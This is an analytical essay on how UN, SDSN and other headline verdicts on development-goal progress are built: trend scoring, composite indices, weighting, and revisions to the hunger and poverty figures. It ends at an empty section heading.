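Target 2.2, on ending malnutrition, has four indicators. One of them covers both wasting and overweight in children, so each of those series makes up an eighth of the target's score. Suppose overweight were getting worse and scored 0.5, while everything else showed moderate progress and scored 3.5. The wasting and overweight indicator would score 2.0. The target would score (3.5 + 2.0 + 3.5 + 3.5) / 4, or 3.1, and the UN would report "moderate progress". The growing number of overweight children would not appear in the headline, and target 2.2 would count towards the 36 per cent rather than the 15 per cent in regression.

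The UN acknowledges that a target's trend may differ from that of any single indicator under it. An average is hard to avoid if each target must have one rating. But the headline regression share covers only targets whose *average* is in regression. The share of targets with at least one worsening series must be at least as high, and is probably a good deal higher. The UN could publish that share from the scores it already has.

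The scoring also distorts the result because the bands have different widths. Moving from a ratio of 0 to 0.1 adds a full point to the score, and so does moving from 0.5 to 0.95. For example, a target might have two series, one that has not moved since 2015 and one that will hit its target exactly. Their ratios are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, the bottom of "moderate progress". Their scores are 1.0 and 4.1, which average 2.5, or "marginal progress". Neither result is obviously wrong, but readers can't see the choice between them in the published verdict.

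Judging whether a target is on track depends on knowing which direction is good. In its 2026 list of series, the UN marks consumer price inflation as something that should increase. It also marks the material footprint per person to increase, but the closely related figure for domestic material consumption per person to decrease. The share of imports that enter free of tariffs is marked to decrease, under a target meant to help developing countries trade. One series, on readiness for health emergencies, has no direction marked.

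These are probably clerical errors, and the UN may have used the right signs in its calculation. If it used the printed ones, a world that consumed more materials per head every year would have counted as making progress on sustainable consumption. Inflation is one of 12 series under target 17.13, so an error there could move the target's score by at most 0.4 points, enough to change a verdict if the score is near a boundary. A producer can easily prevent this kind of mistake by asking someone who did not compile the list to check the column of directions.

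### When experts overrule the formula

The UN lets custodian agencies judge progress themselves where a series has fewer than two global figures, and also lets them adjust the formula's score. Its note gives one example of each.

Target 1.2 is to halve poverty as each country defines it. The UN's statistical tables had no world or regional figures, so the responsible agency used data from individual countries to forecast that fewer than 30 per cent of those countries would halve poverty by 2030. The UN set the score at 3. Target 2.5 is to maintain the genetic diversity of crops and farm animals. The calculation used only the number of plant samples in gene banks, which has grown fast enough to put the target on track. But the agency's experts pointed out that the world is "still far from maintaining the genetic diversity" of livestock, and the UN lowered the score to 4.

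The 3 and 4 here must be the UN's category numbers, which run from 1 to 5, so target 1.2 is rated "marginal progress" and target 2.5 "moderate progress". If they were scores on the continuous scale, the second override would have changed nothing, because a 4 on that scale is still "on track".

Both overrides improve on the formula alone. A count of seeds in a freezer contains no information about cattle breeds, and the UN deserves credit for publishing a worse verdict than its own arithmetic gave. But the note doesn't explain when an agency may intervene, or how to convert a written assessment into a number. The phrase "still far from" the goal led to a moderate verdict for livestock, but another official might have taken it to mean stagnation.

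In a third case, the United Nations had no global figure to judge from. Its 2024 edition of the note, which replaced the three categories with five, lists a score of 4 for targets 4.7, 12.8 and 13.3, which share the indicator on education for sustainable development. The agencies reported that 90 per cent of countries said they had included the subject in their education systems, but that "much more needs to be done" and a quarter of teachers did not feel ready to teach it. The three scores, about 2 per cent of the 135 that the UN published that year, rested on one opinion about a form in which governments reported on themselves. The 2026 note no longer includes this example.

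The United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push*, which announced the 2026 results, describes the 139 judged targets as those "with trend data". That isn't quite right for target 1.2, at least. A transparent table would mark every verdict that an expert had supplied or changed, and show the formula's verdict beside it where there was one. This would add a column to the report and take almost no extra work.

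### The same target from different starting points

Organisations judge not only whether the world will meet a target, but also whether individual regions and countries will. The form of the target can largely determine which of those regions and countries fail.

Midway through the MDG period, the UN, the World Bank and Tony Blair's Commission for Africa all announced that sub-Saharan Africa was on course to miss every goal. Easterly argued that this was partly because of how the goals were written. A target can be a proportional change (cutting child deaths by two thirds), an absolute change (cutting them by 50 per 1,000) or a level (getting every child through primary school), and each form is easier to meet from a different starting point.

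Cutting child mortality by two thirds is harder from a high starting point. Easterly divided 25-year periods between 1960 and 2005 by whether child mortality began above or below the 1990 rate of the median African country. Only 11 per cent of the periods that began above that rate saw a two-thirds cut, which was three times as common in periods that began below it. The periods overlap, so they amount to fewer independent cases than their number suggests, but the pattern is strong. Countries with high mortality typically cut it by 35 to 40 per cent in 25 years, and those with low mortality by 60 to 65 per cent.

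Halving poverty has the same problem for a mathematical reason. Incomes within a country roughly follow a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. In a very poor country, the poverty line falls near the middle of the curve, so a small rise in everybody's income leaves most poor people still below the line. In a richer country, the line falls in the lower tail, and the same growth lifts a large share of poor people above it. In Easterly's simulation, 1 per cent of income growth reduces the poverty rate by 0.5 per cent in the poorest countries and by 4 per cent in the richest.

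Clemens, Kenny and Moss (2004), in *The Trouble with the MDGs*, cite a World Bank estimate that the typical African country would have to grow by at least 7 per cent a year for 15 years to halve poverty. The region had averaged 2.4 per cent over the previous 15 years, and only five countries worldwide had sustained 7 per cent between 1985 and 2000. Clemens, Kenny and Moss also found that the UN had raised its growth target for developing countries by about one percentage point every decade or two since the 1960s, while actual growth had hardly changed.

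A target that requires every country to reach the same level also puts those that start furthest from it at a disadvantage, because they must make the most progress. In 2003 the World Bank called Burkina Faso "seriously off-track" for universal primary education, even though the country had been expanding its schools at more than twice the rate that Western countries managed at a comparable stage.

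As in the electricity example, the verdict on clean water depended on how the target was worded. Between 1970 and 2004, Africa was catching up with other developing regions in the percentage growth of the share of people with clean water, but falling behind in the percentage reduction of the share without it, which was the measure the MDG used.

Easterly compared five ways of writing each target. He found that, for every indicator with adequate data, at least two of the five ways would have made success easier for Africa than for other regions, but the MDGs consistently used one that made it harder. He didn't claim that anybody had done this on purpose, or that Africa was doing well at everything.

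He doesn't identify a neutral form, however, and there probably isn't one. If the target were to cut child deaths by 140 per 1,000, a country that began at 50 could never meet it. The choice depends on one's values. Someone who thinks each child's life counts the same wherever it is saved should look at absolute changes, and by that measure Africa had achieved a great deal.

Jan Vandemoortele, one of the designers of the MDGs, protested that they were meant only for the world as a whole. This is a reasonable defence of the targets, and Easterly accepts that some forms of target make no sense globally, since a completion rate already above 50 per cent can't be doubled. But it doesn't justify the organisations that applied the targets to Africa and announced a failure.

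This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the UN's headline for 2026, which assesses the world as a whole, but it does apply to country scorecards. The SDSN applies similar thresholds to all countries. Under its straight-line rule, with a threshold of 100, a country that raised the share of households with electricity from 20 to 60 per cent in nine years is not on track. A country that went from 90 to 97 per cent in the same period is on track, though its coverage rose less than a fifth as fast. These ratings are correct about which country will reach 100 per cent by 2030 but misleading about which government has done well.

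Clemens and colleagues feared that unrealistic targets would make successes look like failures and so weaken support for aid and reform. In the Center for Global Development's *Eleven Years Later, Were We Right About the Trouble with the MDGs?* (2015), Kenny rated their forecasts of development trends "pretty strong" and those of the political consequences "less strong". He was assessing his own work, but the mixed rating makes his assessment more believable. His rating of the trend forecasts suggests that the historical record is a good guide to how fast countries can progress. A country report could therefore show, next to each "on track" verdict, how quickly other countries have progressed from the same starting point.

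## Combining indicators into one score or ranking

Many organisations give each country one overall score using a composite index, which puts several indicators on a common scale, weights them and averages them. The best-known index for the development goals is the SDSN's SDG Index. In the 2026 edition, Fuller and colleagues ranked 169 countries, from Finland with 87.4 points out of 100 to South Sudan with 39.9.

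Hardly anybody would dispute which of those two is doing better, but ranks in the middle of the table are less informative. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Israel, North Macedonia and Argentina all score 73.9 but have different ranks, from 54 to 57.

### How the SDSN calculates a score

The 2026 index uses 101 global indicators. The SDSN accepts an indicator only if it has data for at least 80 per cent of UN member states with more than a million people, so it tends to exclude subjects with poor data, such as violence against women and food waste. The Sustainable Development Report then uses the following method.

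1. Set two bounds for each indicator. The upper bound, worth 100 points, is the number in the SDG target if there is a suitable one. Otherwise it is universal access, a target from climate or environmental science, or the average of the five best countries. The lower bound, worth 0, is the level that only the worst 2.5 per cent of countries fail to reach.
2. Rescale each country's value *x*. With a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*, the score is 100 × (*x* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*). Values beyond a bound score 0 or 100.
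3. Average the indicators within each goal.
4. Average the 17 goal scores.

The choice of bounds can change a country's score considerably. Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker (2019), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the Sustainable Development Goals Index and Dashboards*, list the bounds for the 2019 edition. For maternal mortality, 814 deaths per 100,000 births scored 0 and 3.4 scored 100. A country at 197, the latest world figure, would score (197 − 814) / (3.4 − 814) × 100, or 76. That score looks good, but the country's ratio is nearly three times the UN's target of 70. If 400 deaths scored 0 instead, the same country would score 51.

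Changes outside the bounds don't affect the score. The country with the worst maternal mortality ratio in the 2019 data, 1,360, could have cut it by 40 per cent without raising its score.

A country generally needs data for 80 per cent of the indicators, or 81 out of 101, to get a rank. Countries that the SDSN has ranked before need only 75 per cent, or 76 indicators. This keeps countries from dropping in and out of the table, but it also means that one country can be ranked while another with the same gaps is not. In 2026, 24 of the UN's 193 members had no rank.

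These rules limit how much data a country can be missing, but not which data. In 2019 a country could pass the 80 per cent test with no data on an entire goal, and the SDSN then used the regional average as its score for that goal. Afghanistan had no poverty figures, so it received the average poverty score of Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where extreme poverty is rare.

### Equal goals and unequal indicators

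The experts whom the SDSN consulted could not agree on which goals matter most, so it gives all 17 the same weight. It adds that governments committed themselves to treating the goals equally. Each goal therefore makes up 5.9 per cent of the total, and its indicators share that weight between them. In the 2019 edition, which had 85 indicators, some goals had far more of them than others:

| Goal | Indicators | Weight of each indicator in the total |
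|---|---|---|
| Reduced inequality | 1 | 5.9% |
| No poverty | 2 | 2.9% |
| Quality education | 3 | 2.0% |
| Climate action | 4 | 1.5% |
| Peace, justice and institutions | 9 | 0.7% |
| Good health | 14 | 0.4% |

The index measured inequality only by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. Its bounds were 63 and 27.5, so a country that lowered its Gini coefficient by one point gained 0.17 points on the index. To gain as much from maternal mortality alone, it would have had to prevent about 320 deaths per 100,000 births, which is far more than the world average rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because preventing that many deaths would also improve a country's scores on newborn deaths and life expectancy. Still, probably nobody would choose this weighting deliberately. It results from the bounds and from having one indicator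 for inequality and fourteen for health.

Errors also affect the overall score more when a goal has few indicators. Fourteen countries, including New Zealand and Singapore, had no Gini coefficient in 2019, so a regional average determined 5.9 per cent of their score.

Giving each goal equal weight is probably less bad than giving each indicator equal weight, which would make health count fourteen times as much as inequality merely because statisticians have collected more health data. Papadimitriou and colleagues sensibly advise finding more indicators for the goals that have few. An index of AI companies or models raises the same problem if it has one test for one risk and fourteen for another.

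### How a good score hides a bad one

The SDG Index uses the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average in which one adds the scores and divides by their number. For a geometric mean, one multiplies the scores and takes the root, here the cube root because there are three. The choice can reverse a ranking, as with these two invented countries:

| | Health | Schooling | Climate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
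|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70.0 | 62.4 |
| Country B | 70 | 66 | 62 | 66.0 | 65.9 |

Country A ranks first on the arithmetic mean because its health and schooling scores compensate, point for point, for its low climate score. If its climate score fell from 30 to 27, three more points on health would restore its mean. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes instead, so to offset the same fall of one tenth, A's health score would have to rise from 90 to 100.

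Compensation has a large effect on the real index. In 2019 Denmark came first overall but 143rd out of 162 countries on responsible consumption and production. The Central African Republic came last overall but second on climate action. Across all countries, the correlation between the index and the consumption goal was −0.68, where −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions. Rich countries buy more, throw away more and import goods whose production pollutes other places. A high rank is good evidence that a country does well on health, schooling and infrastructure, but if anything it suggests that the country does badly on responsible consumption.

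Papadimitriou and colleagues also looked for a single underlying factor behind the 17 goal scores. To claim that the scores reflect a single phenomenon, they would ideally want one factor to explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variation, but the main factor explained 49 per cent. The index therefore measures at least two things as "sustainable development", and they partly conflict.

The auditors suggested that the SDSN consider using a geometric mean to combine scores across goals. Most countries' ranks would have changed little, with an average shift of about four places, but Bosnia and Herzegovina would have dropped 27 places, Singapore 26 and Cuba 18. As of 2026, the SDSN still uses the arithmetic mean. The audit calls the geometric mean "non-compensatory", which is too strong, because a country can still offset a low score on one goal, such as climate, with a high score on another, such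 as health, though less than under the arithmetic mean.

A geometric mean is 0 if any one of the scores is 0. In 2019, at least one country had a Gini coefficient worse than the lower bound, so it scored 0 on inequality. Its overall score would also be 0 unless the analyst replaced that zero with a small positive number, and the result would then depend on which number she picked.

### How far a country's rank can move

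The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) carried out this audit at the SDSN's request. To test the ranking, the auditors rebuilt the index 4,000 times. Each time, they randomly chose whether to drop a group of statistically awkward indicators and whether to combine the goals with an arithmetic or a geometric mean. They also varied the weight of each goal by up to 25 per cent.

The 90 per cent interval for a country's rank was about 13 places wide on average. Denmark stayed first and Sweden second, but Singapore, officially 66th, could rank from 43rd to 100th. The auditors called the ranks "fairly robust". They advised readers to ignore differences of two or three places but said that differences of ten can be meaningful. The SDSN repeats this advice in 2026, although the index now has 16 more indicators.

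The first half of the advice is right, but the second is too generous, because about 60 per cent of countries had intervals wider than ten places. Ranks are also a poor unit because the score gaps between them vary so much. In 2026, Finland is 1.7 points ahead of Denmark, which ranks two places lower, while Azerbaijan, in 52nd place, is only 0.9 points ahead of Fiji, in 62nd.

The audit also did not vary the bounds or the method of filling gaps, and it took the data as correct. The SDSN itself warns that international statistics arrive late and may not reflect recent wars. Ukraine ranks 42nd in 2026, three places above the United States.

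Two other researchers at the JRC reached a much harsher verdict in the same year. Miola and Schiltz (2019), in *Measuring sustainable development goals performance*, ranked the 28 countries then in the European Union on each goal in five ways:

| Measure | Indicators |
|---|---|
| The SDG Index's own goal scores | 88 |
| Simple average of Eurostat indicators | 145 |
| Eurostat indicators projected to 2030 at the past rate | 145 |
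| Simple average of Eurostat indicators that have a target | 85 |
| Average distance to the target, same indicators | 85 |

Slovakia and Luxembourg moved by 15 to 20 places out of 28, depending on the measure, while Italy and Portugal barely moved. Changing the indicators generally mattered more than changing the formula. When calculated from the same 85 indicators, the simple average and the distance to target gave almost the same ranking for most goals, and identical rankings for poverty, hunger and cities. For climate action, only 3 of the 11 Eurostat indicators had a target that the researchers could quantify. Countries that ranked high on those 3 tended to rank low when all 11 were used.

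Miola and Schiltz report that most rankings were consistent across methods, so their results don't support their conclusion that a country's relative position depends "almost entirely" on the method and indicators. Part of the disagreement comes from including a projection to 2030, which doesn't measure where a country stands today. Their test was also harder than the auditors'. EU countries are fairly similar, so small changes in a score move them many places, and a score for a single goal is less stable than the whole index because it uses fewer indicators. Their results are a good reason to distrust goal-by-goal rankings of similar countries, but weak evidence against the broad order of 169 very different ones.

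Comparing ranks from different editions is even more misleading. The SDSN's recalculation of past years with today's indicators shows that China rose from 63rd in 2015 to 49th now. Its published rank fell from 39th in the 2019 edition to 49th in the 2026 edition because the index and the underlying data changed.

### The 17-indicator headline index

A long list of indicators is hard to recalculate for past years because many data series have gaps or start late. If a country's early and latest scores use different indicators, the change between them can be an artefact of the missing data. To limit this, the SDSN measures progress since 2015 with a smaller "headline" index of 17 indicators, one for each goal, and excludes any country that lacks data for more than two of them.

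By this measure, Ethiopia gained 9.7 points and India 9.6 between 2015 and 2025, while Nigeria gained 2.3. These figures are more reliable than a change in the full index would be, because they compare much the same things in both years.

Using one indicator per goal gives a narrow view of each goal. Health is measured only by life expectancy, gender equality by the share of women in parliament, and decent work and economic growth by the share of adults with a bank account. A country's gender score would rise if quotas brought more women into parliament, even if girls were leaving school earlier. Each indicator makes up 5.9 per cent of the overall score, so a country that gains 50 points on internet use adds 2.9 points to its overall score even if nothing else changes.

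The SDSN chose the 17 indicators partly because they correlate well with the goal scores and the full index. The two indices were therefore bound to be similar, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is accurate. An indicator that separates countries well at one date may also be slow to reflect change. For example, life expectancy might change little for years after a country's vaccination programme collapsed.

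The headline index also covers only 146 countries. Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the others face major problems or have gone backwards, often because of conflict. The smaller index reduces the bias from missing years within a country, but it leaves out many of the countries where progress was probably worst, so an average across the 146 will tend to overstate progress.

### Ravallion's case against "mashup" indices

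Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research department, made a more general criticism in *Mashup Indices of Development* (World Bank, 2012). He defines a mashup index as one whose producer can choose the components and weights freely, limited only by the available data. GDP also adds up different things, such as cars and haircuts, but it weights them by their prices, and economists have a theory of what prices mean. They have no comparable theory for adding literacy to life expectancy.

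He complains that producers often don't define what they are measuring, and that they hide the trade-offs between components, test their rankings too weakly, and exaggerate how useful the result is to policymakers.

His best example of a hidden trade-off is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme compiles from life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 the programme switched from adding the three components to multiplying them, mainly so that a high score on one would no longer fully make up for a low score on another. The JRC later suggested the same remedy for the SDG Index. But when a country's income score is close to zero, so is the product, and even a large improvement in health adds almost nothing to it.

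Ravallion calculated that an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe raised its Human Development Index (HDI) score as much as about 50 cents of extra yearly income per person. In the richest countries, the equivalent was almost $9,000. Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years to reach the HDI score of the next-lowest country.

Members of the team behind the HDI replied that no government is supposed to maximise the index, so these numbers are not valuations of life. This defence is weak because the index ranks countries by how well they are doing, which requires treating some amount of income as equal to some amount of life. If that exchange rate is absurd, the ranking based on it is too.

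Ravallion's complaint about robustness tests is also well supported. Index producers often report that scores hardly change under different weights, and give a correlation of 0.95 or more as proof. He compared the 2010 HDI with another published formula and found a correlation of 0.98, yet New Zealand fell from 3rd to 18th and Qatar rose from 38th to 3rd.

Small changes to an index can also change how much money countries receive. The World Bank distributes cheap loans partly according to an index of countries' policies that gives extra weight to governance. This index has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version. But because the loan formula magnifies small differences, the extra weight raised the allocations of 16 of the 77 eligible countries and cut those of 15 others, in each case by at least a fifth.

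On usefulness, he recalls a cabinet minister whose president had told him to do something quickly about the country's low rank in the World Bank's index of business regulation. The minister passed a few simple legal changes and the rank improved markedly, but he readily admitted that the changes were unlikely to do much for the country's development.

The usual answer to such criticism is to build indices more carefully. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote the standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, for the OECD and the JRC. It gives technical guidelines for improving indices that compare and rank countries. The JRC's audit of the SDG Index, based on the handbook's recommendations, is a fair example of what this approach can achieve. The JRC found the negative correlations, identified Singapore as a special case and put an interval around every rank.

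A producer who follows the handbook can find and disclose many of the faults in an index, but can't show that the weights are right, because no statistical test can determine how much inequality is as bad as a given number of deaths. Ravallion shows that some prominent indices contain trade-offs that almost nobody would accept if they saw them. He doesn't show that every index must, and he says that the lesson is not to abandon them. He grants that the HDI has made people pay attention to more than income, and that averaging can reduce the effect of errors in individual series.

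The SDG Index fares better than most. It has a clear purpose, to measure how far countries are from goals that governments agreed on, and its producers publish the method and have submitted it to outside auditors. But its trade-off between inequality and maternal deaths is as hidden as any in the HDI, because readers have to work out from a table of bounds how much of one offsets the other.

### An index or a dashboard

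The alternative to a single score is a dashboard, which displays the indicators separately, usually in traffic-light colours. A dashboard needs no weights, makes gaps visible, and is much more useful to someone deciding what to do. Suppose one district scores 20 on income and 80 on public services, and another scores 80 and 20. Both average 50, which doesn't show that the first needs cash while the second needs clinics. Ravallion uses a similar case to argue that a policymaker given an index should first separate it into its components.

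Hardly anyone can take in a full dashboard. With 101 indicators and 193 countries, it would have almost 19,500 cells. Readers would pick out a few, and a government's press office would pick the favorable ones. An index at least includes the poor results in the total, and journalists who would ignore a table will report a ranking.

The SDSN also publishes dashboards for all 193 countries. The summary version gives each goal one colour, so it still has to combine indicators. To keep strong results from offsetting weak ones, it uses only a country's two worst indicators under each goal. The goal is red only if both are red, and green only if both are green. Finland's excellent schools can't offset its carbon emissions in these dashboards, and even the Nordic countries at the top of the index show significant challenges on consumption, climate, oceans and wildlife.

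This rule has the opposite bias, because a goal with many indicators has more chances to fail. Suppose each indicator has a one in five chance of being red, independently of the others. A goal with 3 indicators will have at least two reds 10 per cent of the time, and a goal with 14 will have them 80 per cent of the time. Real indicators tend to move together, which narrows the gap, but a goal with few indicators will still tend to look better than it should.

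A producer who can publish only a dashboard or an index should choose the dashboard if readers have to act on it. An index is defensible if the aim is to attract attention, but it should give each country's likely range beside its rank, or sort countries into a few broad groups, as Høyland, Moene and Willumsen recommended after finding that the middle ranks of the HDI were very uncertain. It should also show each country's lowest goal score next to its total. The OECD lets visitors to its Better Life Index site set their own weights and see how the ranking changes, and the SDSN could do the same for the 17 goals.

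## How the headlines of the development goals have held up

Anyone can check an old headline against newer data. The MDGs suit this test best because their deadline has passed and the agencies that produced the figures have since revised many of them. The SDG headline has a shorter record, but the UN has published one every year since 2023, and other organisations publish rival versions.

### The hunger figures before and after 2012

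One MDG target was to halve the proportion of people suffering from hunger between 1990 and 2015. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates this proportion from food supplies rather than by counting hungry people. It estimates how much food each country has per person, assumes intake varies around this average in a certain pattern, and works out what share of people fall below a minimum energy requirement. A small change to any of these steps can change the estimated number of hungry people by many millions.

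In 2009 the FAO announced that more than a billion people were undernourished. In 2012 it revised its method in *The State of Food Insecurity in the World*, its yearly report, and the trend in the number of hungry people changed direction:

| Period | Reports of 2009 to 2011 | Report of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 | About 845 million | 1,000 million |
| Mid-2000s | About 850 million | 898 million |
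| 2009 | 1,023 million | 867 million (2007–09) |
| Latest | 925 million (2010) | 868 million (2010–12) |

The old figures showed that the number of hungry people had grown by 9 per cent since the early 1990s, but the new ones showed that it had fallen by 13 per cent and that the year with a billion hungry people was 1990, not 2009. The share of people who were hungry was less sensitive to the change in method. Even by the old method, it had fallen in developing countries from 20 to 16 per cent, because the population had grown faster than the number of hungry people.

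The FAO had brought in new population figures, new data on people's heights (which affect how much energy they need), an allowance for food lost in shops, and a different assumption about how unequally people eat. It also dropped its estimates for the crisis years, which had relied on a US Department of Agriculture model of the effects of high food prices and a recession.

The revision improved the outlook for the target. Undernourishment in developing countries now appeared to have fallen from 23.2 per cent in 1990–92 to 14.9 per cent in 2010–12. If it kept falling at the same pace, it would reach 12.5 per cent in 2015, against a target of 11.6. The UN, which in 2011 had expected many regions to find the target difficult to meet, called it "within reach" in 2013.

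In *How We Count Hunger Matters* (2013), Frances Moore Lappé, Jennifer Clapp and colleagues objected to the FAO's method of counting hungry people. The FAO set its threshold at the energy a person needs for a sedentary life, although many of the world's poorest people do heavy manual work. When the FAO used a threshold for normal activity, it calculated that well over a billion people were hungry. The method also counted only shortages lasting at least a year, so it would miss a family that went hungry for three months when prices rose.

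The FAO largely accepted the second point. It said that its figure measures chronic undernourishment and can't fully capture short price spikes, and it began to publish other indicators alongside it. It defended the lower numbers for 2009 by saying that the crisis had affected consumers in many developing countries less than the FAO had feared. This defence is reasonable, since the billion was a projection rather than a measurement. Critics were understandably suspicious of a revision that turned a rise into a fall three years before the deadline, but at least one of the changes, the allowance for food lost in shops, raised the count.

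In 2015 the FAO put the final figure at 12.9 per cent, down from 23.3 per cent in 1990–92, so the world had narrowly missed the target. But in 2020 the FAO obtained better data on how unequally people eat in China and recalculated its figures back to 2000. Its estimate of the number of hungry people in the world in 2018 dropped from 822 million to 678 million. Its revised share for 2015 was 8.9 per cent of the world's population, less than half of the 18.6 per cent it had given for 1990–92. The fall was large, but nobody can say for certain whether the world halved hunger, because the FAO did not recalculate the 1990–92 figure in the same way and the data were never precise enough to settle such a close result.

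### Did the world halve extreme poverty?

The World Bank measures extreme poverty by comparing household surveys with an international poverty line. It converts local money into dollars of equal purchasing power, which requires a survey of prices around the world. Each new price survey has led the Bank to adopt a new line and recalculate the past:

| Published | Poverty line per day | Share who were poor in 1990 | Share in a later year |
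|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $1.08 at 1993 prices | 29% | 18% in 2004 |
| 2008 | $1.25 at 2005 prices | 42% | 25% in 2005 |
| 2012 | $1.25 at 2005 prices | 43% | 22% in 2008 |
| 2015 | $1.90 at 2011 prices | 37% | 13% in 2012 |
| 2025 | $3.00 at 2021 prices | 43% | 10% in 2025 |

The first three rows give shares of the population of developing countries, and the last two give shares of the world's.

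The 2008 revision was the most dramatic. The Bank had just reported that the number of people in extreme poverty had fallen below a billion, and it now said there were 1.4 billion. China had taken part in the price survey for the first time, and its prices were higher than the Bank had assumed, so Chinese incomes bought less than it had thought. Yet the poverty rate had fallen by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year on both sets of figures. Shaohua Chen and Martin Ravallion, who produced the new estimates, called their paper *The Developing World Is Poorer Than We Thought, But No Less Successful in the Fight against Poverty*.

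In early 2012 the Bank announced that, according to preliminary data, the poverty rate in 2010 was less than half its 1990 level. The world had apparently met the target five years early.

Sanjay Reddy and Thomas Pogge had argued for years that the whole exercise was unsound, because the line wasn't based on what a person needs and the conversion rates reflected the prices of many goods that poor people never buy. Ravallion replied that the line was typical of national poverty lines in the poorest countries, and that poverty had fallen whichever of several lines one used. In 2010 the economist Angus Deaton made a narrower criticism, that much of the 2008 increase came from the way the Bank had reset the line, and less from the new prices.

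These objections are serious for any statement about how many people are poor, but less so for the claim that the poverty rate halved. Measured against the current poverty line of $3.00, the rate fell by far more than half, from 43 per cent in 1990 to under 14 per cent in 2015.

Pogge also complained about the starting date. Governments made the promise in 2000, but the UN measured progress from 1990, so a decade of Chinese growth counted towards a target that didn't yet exist. Starting from the later date wouldn't have changed the verdict, because the poverty rate still more than halved. About 34 per cent of people in developing countries lived on less than $1.25 a day in 1999, and the UN's final estimate for 2015 was 14 per cent.

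The claim that the world halved extreme poverty was true, but it can also mislead, because many readers must have taken it to mean that most poor countries had done so. Outside China, the number of people living on less than $1.25 a day only fell from about 1.2 billion in 1990 to 1.1 billion in 2008. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of people below that line fell from 57 to 41 per cent by 2015, well short of halving, according to the UN's final report on the MDGs.

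### How accurate were the on-track judgements?

The MDG targets also let a reader compare what the UN said a few years before the deadline with what it said at the end:

| Target for 2015 | UN judgement, 2010 to 2013 | Final assessment, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve extreme poverty | Met in 2010 | Met: 47% to 14% |
| Halve the share without improved water | Met in 2010 | Met: 24% to 9% |
| Halve hunger | In doubt, then "within reach" | Narrowly missed: 23.3% to 12.9% |
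| Halve the share without basic sanitation | Off track | Missed: 46% to 32% |
| Cut child mortality by two thirds | Off track | Missed: cut by 53% |
| Cut maternal mortality by three quarters | Off track | Missed: cut by 45% |
| Get all children into primary school | Unlikely | Missed: 91% enrolled |

Six of these seven judgements were right, but most were easy. Two targets had already been met, and most of the four that the UN expected to be missed were a long way off. Only the hunger target was a close call, and the UN's judgement on it changed with the method and then proved slightly too hopeful. The FAO had projected a rate of 12.5 per cent for 2015, quite close to its later estimate of 12.9. The error of 0.4 points was small, but the projected rate was only 0.9 points above the target.

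The comparison also makes the UN's record look a little better than it should, because the same agencies made the early and final judgements with the same indicators. The water judgement, for example, counts as correct in the table even though many "improved" sources were contaminated.

Kenny's team based its 2004 forecasts on how fast countries had developed in the past, so his favourable review of them doesn't show how well the UN's present formula works.

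Twenty-one of the SDG targets were due in 2020, so they provide an early test of the goals. One was to double the least developed countries' share of world exports. According to the United Nations, their share of goods exports rose only from 0.91 per cent in 2015 to 1.13 per cent in 2024, and their share of services exports fell from 0.73 to 0.59 per cent. The world has clearly missed this target. But the UN's formula projects whether each target will be met by 2030, so a target that missed its 2020 deadline could still get an "on track" rating. A report should list such targets separately, because their outcomes are already known.

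### The UN headline from 2023 to 2026

The UN's SDG headline has changed a good deal in four years, mostly for reasons that have little to do with development:

| Report | Targets judged | Classes | Headline | What the headline counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 140 | 3 | 12%, later 15% | On track |
| 2024 | 135 | 5 | 17% | On track |
| 2025 | 137 | 5 | 35% | On track or moderate progress |
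| 2026 | 139 | 5 | 36% | On track or moderate progress |

The Secretary-General's progress report (United Nations, 2023) gave a preliminary estimate that about 12 per cent of targets were on track. *The Sustainable Development Report 2023* (United Nations, 2023), presented to the IAEG-SDGs in October, put the share at 15 per cent. The share of targets that had stalled or gone backwards also rose to 37 per cent, from 30 per cent in the foreword to *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2023* (United Nations, 2023). The world can't have changed this much in a few months, so the difference must come from the data or the assessment.

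The headline share of targets going well doubled between 2024 and 2025 because the second figure included targets making moderate progress. In its 2024 press release, the United Nations (2024) stated that only 17 per cent of targets were on track. A year later, the United Nations (2025) reported that the world was on track *or making moderate progress* on 35 per cent. But the United Nations' *Unlocking the power of data for sustainable development* (2024) shows that another 18 per cent of targets had made moderate progress in 2024, so the share on this combined measure was 35 per cent in both years.

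The UN had made a more technical change in 2024. As the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2024 Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2024) explains, it replaced three classes of progress with five and added the step that converts each trend into a score. It also warned readers not to compare the 2024 results with earlier years. If the old middle class corresponds to the new "moderate" and "marginal" classes, as the labels suggest, a reader can make a rough comparison anyway by merging the five classes back into three:

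| | 2023 (October) | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track or met | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Moderate or marginal progress | 48% | 48% | 53% |
| Stagnation or regression | 37% | 35% | 32% |

The merged figures are much steadier than the headlines. In every edition, roughly one target in six or seven is on track and about a third are stuck or getting worse. The last row shows a modest improvement, but it may not be real, because the method changed after 2023 and the set of targets changed every year.

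The choice of headline measure can also determine whether things seem to be getting better or worse. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of targets on track fell from 23 to 21, while the number on track or making moderate progress rose from 47 to 50. A campaigner could accurately quote the first pair of figures to raise the alarm, and an official could just as accurately quote the second to show results. A report's producer should therefore choose the headline measure before seeing the results and keep to it.

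### When the indicators change under the headline

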